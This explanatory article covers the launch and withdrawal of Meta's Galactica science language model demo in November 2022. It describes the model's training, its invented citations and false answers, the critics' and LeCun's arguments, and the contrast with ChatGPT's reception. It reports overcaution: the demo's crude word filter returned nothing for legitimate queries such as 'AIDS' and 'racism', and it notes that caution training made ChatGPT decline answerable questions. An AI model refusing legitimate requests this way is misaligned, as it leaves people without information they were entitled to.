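# Meta's withdrawal of the Galactica science language model demo in November 2022

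## The model, the public demo and its withdrawal

Meta's research arm, Meta AI, published Galactica, a family of five language models for science, on 15 November 2022. It also released a free web demo where anyone could type a request and read Galactica's reply. Scientists who tried the demo showed that it produced false statements and invented references in the style of research papers, and Meta took it offline on 17 November. OpenAI released ChatGPT thirteen days later, and people have compared the two launches ever since.

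The people who built Galactica belonged to Papers with Code, a free community website for machine learning papers and their code. The site joined Facebook's AI division in December 2019, according to Meta AI's *New code completeness checklist and reproducibility updates* (2020). Facebook bought it from a British company trading as Atlas ML, for a rumoured $40 million, according to International Business Times' *Facebook Acquires Third AI Startup*. Robert Stojnic, who founded the site, is the last author on the Galactica paper. The website closed in July 2025, according to Coursera's *Papers With Code*.

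The team said it built Galactica to address information overload. Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) report in *Galactica* that researchers submitted an average of 516 papers a day to the preprint server arXiv alone in May 2022. In their view, search engines are of limited help because they send readers on to papers, or to encyclopedias and databases that people have to write and maintain by hand. A language model, they suggest, could hold the literature in a single network and write the reviews, encyclopedia articles and lecture notes itself. The launch material, quoted in The Decoder's *Galactica is an open source language model for scientific progress*, described researchers as "buried under a mass of papers". The plan from the start was therefore to replace some of what a search engine does, which makes a wrong answer more harmful.

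### How Galactica worked

A language model is a program trained to predict the next piece of text, called a token. A token may be a word, part of a word or a single character, and Galactica's vocabulary holds about 50,000 of them. During training, the program assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a passage. The training process then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. To write, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the prediction. The Conversation's *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* compares this to playing a word-guessing game over and over.

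The procedure rewards text that resembles the training text, and a false sentence can resemble it as closely as a true one. Researchers call it hallucination when a model presents false or invented content as fact.

Galactica's developers trained it on 106 billion tokens of text they had selected, whereas most large models of the period learned from huge, largely unfiltered collections of web pages. Scientific papers supplied 83 percent of the tokens, and most of the rest came from code, textbooks, encyclopedias and databases of molecules and proteins. Press reports repeated the figure of 48 million papers, but according to Taylor and colleagues' appendix, about 40 million of these were abstracts only, because the full texts were not open access. That leaves roughly eight million full papers. The team also excluded whole fields, including psychology, economics, history and political science,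 from one of its main sources because of doubts about quality.

The five models range from 125 million to 120 billion parameters (weights). The collection of 106 billion tokens was small for the largest model. DeepMind had trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The Galactica team made up part of the difference by going through the collection about 4.25 times, for a total of 450 billion training tokens. Earlier research had suggested that repeating text could do harm, but the Galactica models' predictions on text outside the training set kept improving through four passes. The team stopped training when the largest model began to get worse at the start of the fifth.

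In the second departure, the Galactica team mixed worked tasks, such as questions with their answers, into the original training text. These prompts came to 358 million tokens, about 0.3 percent of the whole. More than three quarters of those tokens dealt with chemical properties, and only about 5 million were dialogue. Next-word training alone produces a base model, which continues text but has not been trained to follow instructions or decline requests. Developers can add that training afterwards through instruction tuning and human feedback, which teach a model to answer requests in ways that human raters prefer. Taylor and colleagues did not offer their method as a substitute for instruction tuning, which they named as useful follow-up work.

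In practice, Galactica therefore behaved much like a base model. The developers wrote in their user guide, which Ecosyste.ms' *Model API for GALACTICA* reproduces, that it was "not instruction tuned" and needed the correct prompts to give good results. In one of their own examples, the prompt gives a force and an acceleration and asks for the mass of the object. The model outputs a different exercise, about the force needed to accelerate a mass of 3 kilograms, and begins to solve it. This is a reasonable continuation of a physics worksheet, but it is useless as an answer, which is what a visitor to a web page with a text box would expect.

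### The citation token

The way Galactica produced references mattered most for what followed. In the training text, the team replaced each citation with a citation token, [START_REF], followed by the title of the cited work, its first author's surname and a closing marker. From millions of papers, the model learned to put a title after this token, and which titles tend to follow which contexts.

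One of the paper's test prompts reads "In this paper we use ResNet method", followed by the citation token. ResNet is a design for image-recognition networks, and the right reference is *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, by He and colleagues. The program first computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The citation token favours words that begin titles, and the word "ResNet" should favour "Deep" among them. The program adds "Deep" to the text and runs again on the longer version, where "Residual" is now likely, and carries on in this way through the surname to the closing marker. If the tokens of the reference are t₁ to tₙ, the probability of the whole is a product:

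P(reference | context) = P(t₁ | context) × P(t₂ | context, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | context, t₁ … tₙ₋₁)

Each factor measures how well one token fits the text before it. The program does not check whether a paper with that title exists or consult a catalogue. It generates the title from its weights alone. This works for ResNet because so many papers cite the original that its true title is also the most likely string of words. For a method that the training text mentions once, the weights hold very little information, but the same multiplication still produces a title and an author's surname that sound plausible for the field.

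Taylor and colleagues measured how often the references were correct, using machine learning concepts from the Papers with Code site, concepts from other fields, and paper passages cut off just before a citation. For comparison, they ran conventional search systems on the same items. One matched the words of the query against an index of references, and others compared numerical representations of the query and the paper. The table gives the best search result on each test, with percentages converted into approximate counts.

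| Test | Items | Galactica 120B correct | Best search system correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning concepts | 644 | 51.9% (about 334) | 30.9% (about 199) |
| Concepts from other fields | 110 | 69.1% (about 76) | 17.3% (about 19) |
| Passages cut before a citation | 1,869 | 36.6% (about 684) | 8.2% (about 153) |

Galactica did best in every comparison, by a factor of four or more in two of them. But it got nearly two thirds of the passages wrong, and the passages were the task closest to what a researcher drafting a paper would want from it.

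The accuracy scores count all wrong answers equally, but the systems fail in different ways. A search system can return only papers in its index, so its wrong answers are real papers that the reader can open and reject. A wrong answer from Galactica may also be a real paper, or it may be a paper that does not exist.

An experiment in the paper's appendix separates hallucinated references from other incorrect ones, though only for a model of 6.7 billion parameters. The researchers asked it for the papers behind 1,705 machine learning methods and sorted the results by how often each paper was cited in the data. For papers cited once, 13.8 percent of the references were correct, 31.7 percent were incorrect but not hallucinated, and 54.5 percent were hallucinated. For papers with at least 500 citations, 78.6 percent were correct and none were hallucinated. The researchers also tried identifying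 papers by alphanumeric codes instead of titles. For papers cited once, this reduced the hallucinated share to 3.5 percent, but also reduced the correct share to 1.8 percent.

Meta's researchers kept the titles for accuracy and acknowledged the trade-off. The largest model probably invented fewer references than this smaller one, since the paper associates the problem with smaller models, but no published breakdown confirms this. Either way, the pattern is a weakness in a tool meant to reduce information overload, because researchers already know the famous papers in their field and need help with the obscure ones, where the model was most likely to make something up.

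Galactica's results on other tests were strong by the standards of 2022. The largest Galactica model scored 20.4 percent on MATH, a set of competition problems, against 8.8 percent for Google's much larger PaLM. Minerva, a version of PaLM with further training on mathematical text, reached 33.6 percent. Galactica got 68.2 percent right when asked for 434 well-known equations by name, compared with 49.0 percent for OpenAI's GPT-3.

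On TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, Galactica scored 26 percent and OPT, Meta's general-purpose model, scored 21 percent. Taylor and colleagues called Galactica's performance low in absolute terms and concluded that poor training data could not be the only reason language models struggle with the test. The result supports that conclusion and suggests that carefully chosen training data would not by itself make a model truthful.

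"Galactica: A Large Language Model for Science" did not present the model as finished. Under future work, it said that language models need "assurances that their generations are correct and factual", and that developing such a verification layer was critical for production use. It also recommended adding retrieval, so that the model could look up documents as it writes. Galactica had neither a verification layer nor retrieval when the demo opened.

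### From launch to withdrawal

Meta's publicity made bolder claims than the paper. The company announced that Galactica "can summarize academic papers, solve math problems, generate Wiki articles", write scientific code, and annotate molecules and proteins, according to an MIT Technology Review report excerpted in Slashdot's *Meta's Latest Large Language Model Survived Only Three Days Online*. Hasnain quotes the same report as saying that Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, tweeted on launch day that from a typed text Galactica "will generate a paper with relevant references, formulas, and everything". Of these claims, the promise of "relevant references" is the least consistent with the figures above.

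Each output in the demo also carried a warning in fine print, which AI Business' *Meta’s Galactica AI Criticized as ‘Dangerous’ for Science* quotes: "WARNING: Outputs may be unreliable! Language Models are prone to hallucinate text." Meta did tell users about the weakness, but the warning was the same under every output, so it didn't help readers tell a real reference, such as ResNet, from an invented one.

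In comments that Willison (2023) reproduced, Ross Taylor, the paper's first author, said a year later that the team had wanted a public demo to learn what scientific questions people would ask a language model. That information would have been useful for later instruction tuning and human feedback. The team assumed good faith and relied on disclaimers. Taylor conceded that the overstretched team of eight had erred in "releasing demo of a base model without checks".

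The Galactica team created its public code repository on the morning of Tuesday 15 November, and the demo launched later that day. Meta took it down early on Thursday 17 November, according to Vice's *Facebook Pulls Its New AI for Science Because It's Broken and Terrible*. Papers with Code announced the decision on Twitter, in a message that *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022) prints in full. Papers with Code thanked people for trying the demo and for their feedback, said it had "paused the demo for now", and added that its "models are available for researchers who want to learn more". It gave no reason for the pause. When Vice asked for comment, Meta pointed to the same statement.

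The demo was online for about two days, from 15 to 17 November 2022, though accounts differ on whether it lasted two days or three. Andrew Ng, a machine learning researcher, wrote in the letter that opens *Meta released and quickly withdrew a demo of its Galactica language model* that Meta withdrew the demo two days after releasing it. VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023) also gives 17 November as the end but says the model lasted "only three days", which is consistent if Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday each count as a day.

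The word "paused" left open the possibility that the demo would return. On 18 November it was still offline, and LeCun was also calling the project paused, according to an update to The Decoder's *Danger to science* (2022). Changes to the team's user guide suggest that the idea of a return lapsed. An early copy from Papers with Code includes the sentence "A demo is available at galactica.org", while the later version refers readers to that address only for "more information". The repository last changed in March 2023.

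Meta withdrew only the demo, and people could still get Galactica's weights without applying to the company. *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* incorrectly reported that the models were now available only to researchers who asked for access, an arrangement known as a gated release. Janelle Shane, who writes the blog AI Weirdness, missed the demo but later tested a copy of one of the smaller models hosted on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

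The weights of all five models were still on Hugging Face in July 2026. Meta AI's *GALACTICA 120 B (huge)* gives their licence as Creative Commons BY-NC 4.0, which lets anyone share and adapt the weights with attribution but forbids commercial use. The code has the more permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Only the code was therefore fully open source, although the team wrote that it was open-sourcing the model.

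Running the largest model takes a server full of specialised chips, so withdrawing the demo put the model out of reach for most casual users. It also removed the page that showed a warning under every answer. For people who download the weights, the warnings are in the model card, where Meta AI advises against production use without safeguards and notes that hallucination is worst for less cited scientific concepts.

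## The critics' case and Yann LeCun's defence

Many of the critics were scientists who had tested the demo on topics from their own fields, where they could recognise a wrong answer. They complained about false text that read like research and about Meta's publicity. They also found that the demo would write harmful text on request but refused some legitimate subjects. LeCun replied on Twitter that week, and at more length in the comments on a statistics blog.

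### False text that read like research

Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany, posted the results of his Galactica tests on Twitter on 17 November. "In all cases, it was wrong or biased but sounded right and authoritative," he wrote in the thread, which Vice quoted. Some of the articles Galactica generated for him cited nonexistent papers and code repositories under the names of real people. Albert Pumarola and Thiemo Alldieck were two of the researchers credited with invented work, according to AI Business.

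Black worried less about the demo's users than about everyone who would later read the text it produced. He expected that text to slip into real submissions, where it would be hard to detect. Researchers would then be cited for papers they had never written, and later authors would copy those citations into their own work. According to The Decoder, he warned of an era of "deep scientific fakes" and thought a notice about hallucination was not enough, because nobody could recall the text once it was in circulation. His fear was plausible. The startup GPTZero later found invented citations in at least 53 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, according to Fortune (2026).

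Mathematicians had similar results. Van Doorn and Commelin (2022) posted theirs on a forum for users of Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. When Commelin entered "Liquid Tensor Experiment", the name of a project to check a theorem of Peter Scholze's in Lean, Galactica described a video game published by Ubisoft.

Commelin also asked for Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. The theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Galactica instead wrote that if an odd prime p divides aᵖ + bᵖ − cᵖ, then p divides a, b or c. This is a different statement and a false one, though it looks like number theory. For example, when p = 3, a = 1, b = 1 and c = 2, the expression equals −6, which is divisible by 3, but neither 1 nor 2 is. A reader needs some mathematics to see the problem, which is what Black meant by text that sounds right.

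Other failures were obvious. One user asked whether vaccines cause autism, which they do not, and the reply included "The answer is yes. Vaccines do cause autism. The answer is no." David Chapman, who has a doctorate in AI, got an article about bears in space. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of language models, shared that example in *A Few Words About Bullshit* within hours of the launch, along with others that he called "pitch perfect and utterly bogus imitations of science and math". He also found that 85 percent of Galactica's biography of him was wrong.

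The demo could do better than this. A commenter on the blog of Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, posted an unedited Galactica article on word embeddings, a standard way of representing words as lists of numbers. The article is a competent introduction, but thousands of machine learning papers explain the subject, so it fits the pattern in the citation tests, where Galactica did well on famous papers and badly on obscure ones. The researchers who tried the demo for The Conversation asked about technical concepts from their own fields. The answers used the right buzzwords but got the details wrong and mixed up related algorithms. The researchers argued that an explanation is no use if only an expert can check it.

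### What Meta had promised

Carl Bergstrom, a biologist at the University of Washington who studies how information spreads, objected mainly to how Meta presented the model. In a tweet reproduced by The Algorithmic Bridge, he wrote that Galactica "pretends to be a portal to knowledge" but was really "just a random bullshit generator", though he did not mean that it set out to deceive anyone. He compared it to the game of typing half a sentence and letting autocomplete finish it, according to Gizmodo's *Meta AI Bot Contributed to Fake Research and Nonsense Before Being Pulled*.

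Meta's website presented Galactica as "a new interface to access and manipulate what we know about the universe" (quoted in Ars Technica's *New Meta AI demo writes racist and inaccurate scientific literature, gets pulled*, 2022). After the criticism, a Meta spokesperson told reporters that Galactica was "not a source of truth" and that the company had no product plans for it. LeCun described it as a "super predictive keyboard" that suggests what an author is likely to type next. Gelman replied that he had taken LeCun's launch-day tweet to mean that the model wrote the whole paper.

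Ross Taylor, the lead author, later gave an account that supports both descriptions. In a 2024 interview with Lambert, *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents*, he said the team had an agreement with Overleaf, an online editor for scientific papers, to supply a writing assistant that would suggest citations. This fits LeCun's comparison of Galactica to a keyboard. But the team also imagined that people would ask a language model about new methods instead of searching for them. Bergstrom was right about that ambition, and the model on the website was not good enough to meet it.

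### Harmful text and blocked words

Within hours, users were also posting offensive results. Gizmodo reported that a request about linguistic prejudice produced the claim that Black people "don't have a language of their own". Another user got an encyclopedia entry about an imaginary research paper called "The benefits of eating crushed glass".

LeCun thought these tests were unfair because the users had asked for what they got. He wrote on Gelman's blog that it was like calling for a ban on kitchen knives "because you can stab people with them". LeCun had also said that Meta released the demo so that people could find its weaknesses, and Gelman thought these prompts did that. Gelman added that someone might well want antisemitic articles in bulk, to flood search results. When LeCun complained about quick trials, Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, replied that the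 home page invited visitors to submit a title for a wiki article.

Meta's researchers had tested Galactica for bias before the launch, with fairly good results. One test, CrowS-Pairs, consists of 1,508 pairs of sentences in which one sentence is more stereotyped than the other. An unbiased model would favour the more stereotyped sentence half the time. Taylor and colleagues reported that Galactica did so 60.5 percent of the time, compared with 67.2 percent for GPT-3 and 69.5 percent for OPT. Tests of this kind measure a model's bias when nobody has asked it for biased text. They give little idea of what it will write when a user requests a racist article, and anyone could make such a request through the demo.

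Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, warned that a more advanced version of Galactica might use its knowledge of chemistry and virology to help someone make chemical weapons or bombs. He wanted Meta to add filters and to test its models for such hazards before release. He also said that Meta's AI division, unlike DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, had no safety team. According to The Conversation, Meta had earlier in 2022 dissolved its Responsible Innovation team, which was responsible for addressing potential harms from the company's products. LeCun's general response was that critics overestimated the risks and did not weigh the benefits fairly. That may be right about Galactica, but it doesn't address Hendrycks's concern about stronger models or the testing that Meta could have done in advance.

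The demo did have a crude filter. Vice reported that Willie Agnew, a computer science researcher, got no results for the queries "queer theory", "racism" and "AIDS". Taylor confirmed to Lambert that the team had blocked certain words, and said this caused another backlash because a blocked word is often harmless in context. The demo therefore returned nothing for AIDS, which has an enormous medical literature, but wrote about the benefits of eating glass. Agnew's is the one complaint that LeCun's defence does not answer, because the knife comparison is about misuse and Agnew was not misusing the demo.

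### LeCun's wider defence

LeCun mainly argued that people had misunderstood the tool's purpose. "This tool is to paper writing as driving assistance is to driving," he tweeted, as quoted in Ashish Abraham's *Galactica: AI Of Science By Science For Science*. He said it would not write papers automatically but would greatly reduce the mental effort of writing them. Real articles, including those written with Galactica's help, would still contain new and interesting science. On this view, a wrong suggestion would only briefly irritate a competent author. Even the critics in The Conversation allowed that the model might at best serve as "fancy autocomplete" for people who already knew their subject.

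LeCun also pointed out that people had worried for years about the misuse of language models, and that it largely had not happened. This was a reasonable reading of the evidence in November 2022. The Decoder observed at the time that similarly powerful models were already open source and that no AI-driven flood of fake news seemed to have followed.

The warnings on the site strengthen his case, because anyone who read them knew roughly what Black was going to find. They said that there were no guarantees of truthful output, even from large models trained on high-quality data, and that false text might still look "very authentic and highly confident". Taylor later said, in the comments that Willison reproduced, that the demo had four disclaimers about hallucination.

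The defence is strongest for an author who checks every line, and both the driving comparison and the warnings depend on such checking. Black was concerned about later readers, such as a reviewer or a student, who see the text without the warnings and don't know that a program wrote it. LeCun replied that such harms had been predicted before and had not happened. That was a fair point about the past, but few people outside the field had yet used a language model.

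Much of LeCun's irritation was about tone. He wrote that most of the critics had never tried Galactica, that some had accused his colleagues of unethical behaviour, and that others disliked anything connected with Meta. When the demo closed, he tweeted, "It's no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it. Happy?" He also linked approvingly to a post that blamed Marcus and others for the loss of the demo, on the grounds that they had "abused the model and misrepresented it".

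Gelman responded to LeCun in *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can’t handle criticism of the work he hypes*. He wrote that Meta itself had decided to remove the demo and that Marcus did not work there. He asked what LeCun would have preferred, since critics could not be expected to keep quiet just so a company would leave its software online. He found the official statement much more sensible.

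LeCun replied in the comments that the Papers with Code team had taken the demo down itself. Gelman answered that in that case it was the team's decision, and it still did not seem fair to blame the critics. He thought language models were "really cool", regretted the withdrawal and admitted that he could only judge Galactica second-hand. He was right on the narrow question of blame for the withdrawal, because the critics had no control over the demo. LeCun had better grounds to complain about the personal attacks, and people who disagreed with him about the release supported him on that.

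### Ng, Conitzer and Taylor

In *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident*, Andrew Ng called the research "technically interesting and impressive" and asked for less vitriol towards people who were doing their best. He saw exciting uses for the model and a risk of large-scale fakery, and did not know which would prove larger. He would therefore have preferred a more thorough assessment before the demo opened, perhaps through limited-access trials in which outsiders could test whether the tool was useful and the developers could work on reducing harm.

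Ng also attributed part of the reaction to distrust of Meta. Stability AI had released Stable Diffusion, a model that makes images from text, with few safeguards and had met little criticism. He did not think this double standard was necessarily unfair, because a company's track record matters and a large company can push a new product to far more people. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, imagined that Galactica had desirable uses despite its flaws, but thought Meta should have done serious user studies first and been more forthcoming about undesirable uses.

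Taylor has conceded much of this. He admitted in 2023 that the demo had gone out "without checks". He also said that the team, about a tenth the size of others working on language models, had anticipated possible criticisms but lost sight of them under the workload. He still thought that journalists had asked the model questions outside its domain.

A year later he gave Lambert a slightly different account, saying that the demo was a risk the team had decided to take. OpenAI had perhaps 200 people, language models were not a priority at Meta, and the team wanted to be first. They suspected that the public might not be ready, especially with Meta's name attached, but went ahead anyway. By then he was calling the criticism "obviously overblown", and Lambert agreed. The two accounts are compatible, since an overworked team can also take a deliberate gamble, but the second makes the launch sound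 less like an oversight.

Taylor also offered a technical excuse for the invented references. When a language model writes, a setting called temperature controls how often it picks something other than the likeliest token. If the model gives token i the probability pᵢ, a temperature of T changes it to:

p′ᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

At a temperature of 1, the probabilities don't change, and as the temperature approaches zero, the program always picks the most likely token. Taylor said the team set the demo to 0.7 because this gave better prose, though it made citations less accurate.

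A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a title is ten tokens long, and at each step the right token has a probability of 90 percent and a single wrong one has 10 percent. Near zero temperature, the program produces the right title every time. At a temperature of 0.7, the right token's probability rises to about 96 percent, but the program has to choose it ten times in a row, so it gets the whole title right only about 65 percent of the time. In the other 35 percent of cases, at least one token is wrong, which is enough to produce the title of a paper that doesn't exist.

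The excuse is plausible for papers the model had learned well, but less so for obscure ones, where the most likely title may itself be invented. Taylor doubted that a better model or human feedback would have changed the outcome. He thought the public was never going to accept this technology first from a big company with Meta's reputation, which still suffered from the 2016 American election.

### Why the demo came down

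Papers with Code gave no reason when it announced the pause. Within days, LeCun said the team was "so distraught by the vitriol on Twitter" that it took the demo down. He wrote on Gelman's blog that the decision did not come from public relations, marketing or the management of Meta's research lab. A year later Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice-president for AI research, told VentureBeat that Meta had pulled the demo "to make sure that people were not misled into using it".

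Both explanations can be true, since a team under attack might also have worried about misleading people. Pineau's implies that the critics had identified a real problem and Meta acted on it, while LeCun's implies that abuse led Meta to withdraw a demo that had little wrong with it.

Taylor, who was on the team, told Lambert that he wasn't sure he was able to talk about the withdrawal, and that people would be astonished if they knew "the true reasons". His remark fits poorly with both explanations, since neither an upset team nor concern for users would astonish anyone, and LeCun had already made the first public. But Taylor only hinted at other reasons, and his remark does not show who made the decision or why.

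Pineau also claimed in the same interview that Galactica hallucinated less than other models because Meta had fine-tuned it on scientific literature. The team had in fact trained it on that literature from the start. More importantly, the Galactica paper does not directly compare how often different language models hallucinate. The closest evidence is its TruthfulQA results, in which the largest Galactica model scored a few points higher than OPT. The three smallest Galactica models scored only 19 percent, the same as BLOOM, another open model, so scientific training alone did not produce the advantage. The scores come from a multiple-choice version of the test, in which a model selects an answer and cannot invent one.

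The citation tests do not support Pineau either, because Taylor and colleagues compared Galactica's references only with those of search systems, which cannot invent papers. Galactica may well have made fewer mistakes than its rivals about equations and well-known science, but nobody at Meta had published a measurement of its accuracy in the long articles that visitors requested from the demo.

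## Why ChatGPT was received differently two weeks later

OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022, fifteen days after Meta launched Galactica. Like the Galactica demo, it was a free web page with a text box and gave confident wrong answers. More than a million people tried it within days, according to an article in Communications of the ACM. Nolan's *ChatGPT was treated like the 'second coming of the messiah'* includes an estimate by the analytics firm Similarweb that the site drew more than 100 million users within two months.

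OpenAI (2022) admitted the weakness in its announcement. The first limitation it listed was that ChatGPT "sometimes writes plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers". The company called the launch a research preview, asked users to report problems and ran a feedback contest with prizes of up to $500 in credits.

Experts complained about ChatGPT too. According to the Communications of the ACM article, it made all the same kinds of mistakes as its predecessors. *The ChatGPT chatbot from OpenAI is amazing, creative, and totally wrong* answered "Absolutely not" to the question of whether ChatGPT was a good source of information about the world. *More Plausible Text, Familiar Failings* describes an "avalanche of tweets" from AI professionals about the chatbot's failures and successes. But far more people enjoyed using ChatGPT than had enjoyed Galactica, and OpenAI kept it online.

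### How human feedback changed the model

OpenAI built ChatGPT from a model in its GPT-3.5 series, which finished training in early 2022. Like Galactica, models of this kind first learn to predict the next token. OpenAI then added three stages of training that Meta had not given Galactica.

In the first stage, human trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, sometimes with help from model-written suggestions. OpenAI trained the new model on these conversations and on the data from InstructGPT, an earlier model it had trained to follow instructions. The new model was still trained to predict the next token, but the text to predict was now a helpful reply to a request. After a physics question, the most likely continuation became an answer, whereas Galactica might have produced another exercise.

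The second stage produces a separate program called a reward model. Trainers looked at several possible replies to the same message and ranked them from best to worst. The reward model learns to give each reply a score, r, that reproduces those rankings. In the usual formula, the probability that a trainer prefers reply A to reply B depends on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

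If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula predicts that a trainer will choose A about 73 percent of the time. Training adjusts the reward model to raise the predicted probability of the choices trainers made.

In the third stage, the chatbot writes replies, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the chatbot's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. OpenAI said it used the same methods as for InstructGPT, with slight differences in data collection. There, the algorithm tries to increase roughly this quantity:

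r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

Here x is the request and y is the reply. π is the probability of that reply under the model in training, and π₀ is its probability under the model from the first stage. The second term penalizes drift from that earlier model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the chatbot could drift towards strange text that the reward model scores too highly.

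Given the title "The benefits of eating crushed glass", for example, a base model would naturally continue with a list of benefits. If trainers rank a warning above that list, the reward model scores the warning higher, and the third stage of training makes it the more likely reply.

OpenAI compared ChatGPT with InstructGPT on a question about Christopher Columbus coming to the United States in 2015. ChatGPT pointed out that Columbus died in 1506 and then offered to imagine the visit. InstructGPT wrote that Columbus had come in 2015 and was very excited to be there. OpenAI picked the example, so it is only an illustration. But InstructGPT had also learned from human feedback, so feedback alone did not guarantee the better answer. The new conversations used to train ChatGPT, or its newer underlying model, may have mattered as much.

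None of the three stages checks facts. OpenAI said that reinforcement learning had no source of truth to compare replies with, and that training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly. OpenAI also said that the trainers' examples could mislead the model, because the ideal answer depends on what the model has learned, not on what the trainer knows. If a trainer supplies the date of an obscure battle that the model never learned, the example trains the model to state dates it hasn't learned.

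Invented references are especially hard to remove through human feedback. A trainer may well prefer a reply with five neat references to one with none, and would have to look them up to discover that two are invented. OpenAI acknowledged that its trainers favoured longer answers that looked more comprehensive. A model that makes up facts can therefore get high ratings, just as it can predict text well. Human feedback could remove much of the behaviour that had produced Galactica's worst screenshots without removing the invented references.

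### LeCun's explanation

Yann LeCun told reporters in January 2023 that "in terms of underlying techniques, ChatGPT is not particularly innovative", and that OpenAI was not particularly advanced compared with other labs, according to NYU Tandon's *ChatGPT is 'not particularly innovative,' and 'nothing revolutionary'*. He then said on Twitter that he was correcting a public perception and was not criticizing OpenAI's work. He also said that Galactica produced less false information than ChatGPT and was withdrawn because of a backlash "fueled by anti-Meta prejudice", according to The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief Yann LeCun calls ChatGPT "not particularly innovative"*.

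By December 2023 he was putting it more sharply, telling Forbes that people had treated ChatGPT like the "second coming of the messiah", as Nolan reported. He was surprised by how impressed people are by such a tool "if it doesn't come from a big tech company". He repeated the messiah comparison in a 2025 talk, saying that five people had built Galactica and that ChatGPT followed three weeks later. Ross Taylor put the team at eight, the paper lists nine authors, and the gap was fifteen days. These errors do little harm to his argument, since the shorter gap makes the contrast more striking.

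LeCun's explanation concerns large technology companies in general. In *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident*, Andrew Ng blamed distrust of Meta in particular, saying its pursuit of user engagement had contributed to social polarisation and the spread of disinformation. Google provides a partial test because it did not have Meta's reputation. In February 2023, its promotional material for Bard, a rival to ChatGPT, contained a wrong answer, and Google lost $100 billion in market value in a day, according to AI Business' *WAICF '23* (2023). This favours LeCun's broader explanation, though a share price reflects investors' fears about a business and is weak evidence of what scientists will forgive.

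The reception of Meta's other products is harder to interpret as evidence that the company's name hurt Galactica. BlenderBot 3, released in the summer of 2022, offered conversation, as ChatGPT later did, and still got a barrage of bad press, but the chatbot's behavior may explain this. *Meta’s A.I. chief says ChatGPT’s tech is ‘not particularly innovative’* (Carpenter, 2023) describes it as sometimes incoherent, offensive or conspiracy-minded. Developers also eagerly took up Llama, Meta's next major language model, only three months after Galactica. Meta's name probably made the criticism of Galactica harsher, but it does not seem to have been enough to make a model fail if people found it useful.

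### Better behaviour and a smaller promise

LeCun was right that the methods were familiar, and OpenAI's announcement supports him, but users were judging the result. He allowed that ChatGPT was "well put together", and Carpenter argued that this was what mattered, because ChatGPT had reached "a certain threshold of reliability" despite its faults. In a quick test at launch, PopSci's *OpenAI’s new chatbot offers solid conversations and fewer hot takes* found that it avoided at least the worst answers when asked about public figures and political controversies. Galactica's filter had blocked particular words, while OpenAI ran a separate moderation system to warn about or block some unsafe content, and admitted that it would miss some unsafe content and flag some that was safe.

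LeCun said in January 2023 that if ChatGPT was now better than Galactica, it was because OpenAI had spent two months collecting feedback from millions of users and paying cheap labour to label it. That feedback may have helped. Both companies planned to learn from public use, but OpenAI had already trained ChatGPT on the ranked replies described above before the launch.

The two companies also made different promises. OpenAI offered a chatbot that could answer follow-up questions and admit mistakes, while Meta offered access to scientific knowledge and help with writing papers. An invented reference is a more serious fault in a research paper than in a casual conversation. Galactica's pitch drew in specialists, who asked about their own subjects and could see the errors at once. Many of ChatGPT's first users wanted a poem, where a mistake matters less, or help with code, where a mistake can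 show up when the program fails to run.

Joelle Pineau of Meta gave a similar explanation a year later. "The gap between the expectation, and where the research was, was too big," she told VentureBeat. She described the launch as low-key and said that Meta never intended people to use Galactica to write their papers. That is hard to reconcile with LeCun's launch-day tweet, in which he promised that use. She conceded that Meta had probably misjudged the expectations.

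Warnings explain little of the difference, since both sites told users that the answers might be false. The models' training and what the companies promised explain more of it than Meta's reputation does, because they also explain what people complained about. Taylor may still be right to doubt that human feedback would have saved Galactica, since nobody can rerun the launch with a better-trained model.

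### Invented references in the two systems

A fair test of the double standard would give Galactica and ChatGPT the same requests and count the invented references in each model's answers. Nobody appears to have published such a test, so neither LeCun's claim that Galactica was more truthful nor the opposite claim has direct support.

Walters and Wilder found in 2023 that 55 percent of the references from GPT-3.5, the model series behind the original ChatGPT, were entirely fabricated, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026). This figure can be compared with those for the smaller Galactica model that Meta's researchers tested.

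| Model | Task | Invented references |
|---|---|---|
| Galactica, 6.7 billion parameters | Name the paper behind a method, for papers cited once | 54.5% |
| Galactica, 6.7 billion parameters | The same, for papers with at least 500 citations | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | Supply references on 42 topics from many fields | 55% |
| GPT-4 | The same | 18% |

The near-identical figures in the first and third rows are a coincidence. Galactica had to recall a particular paper each time, whereas the OpenAI models could choose which works to cite and could have kept to famous ones. Results for OpenAI's models also vary with the test. According to *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026), Agrawal and colleagues found that error rates fell from more than 70 percent to just under 50 percent across GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4.

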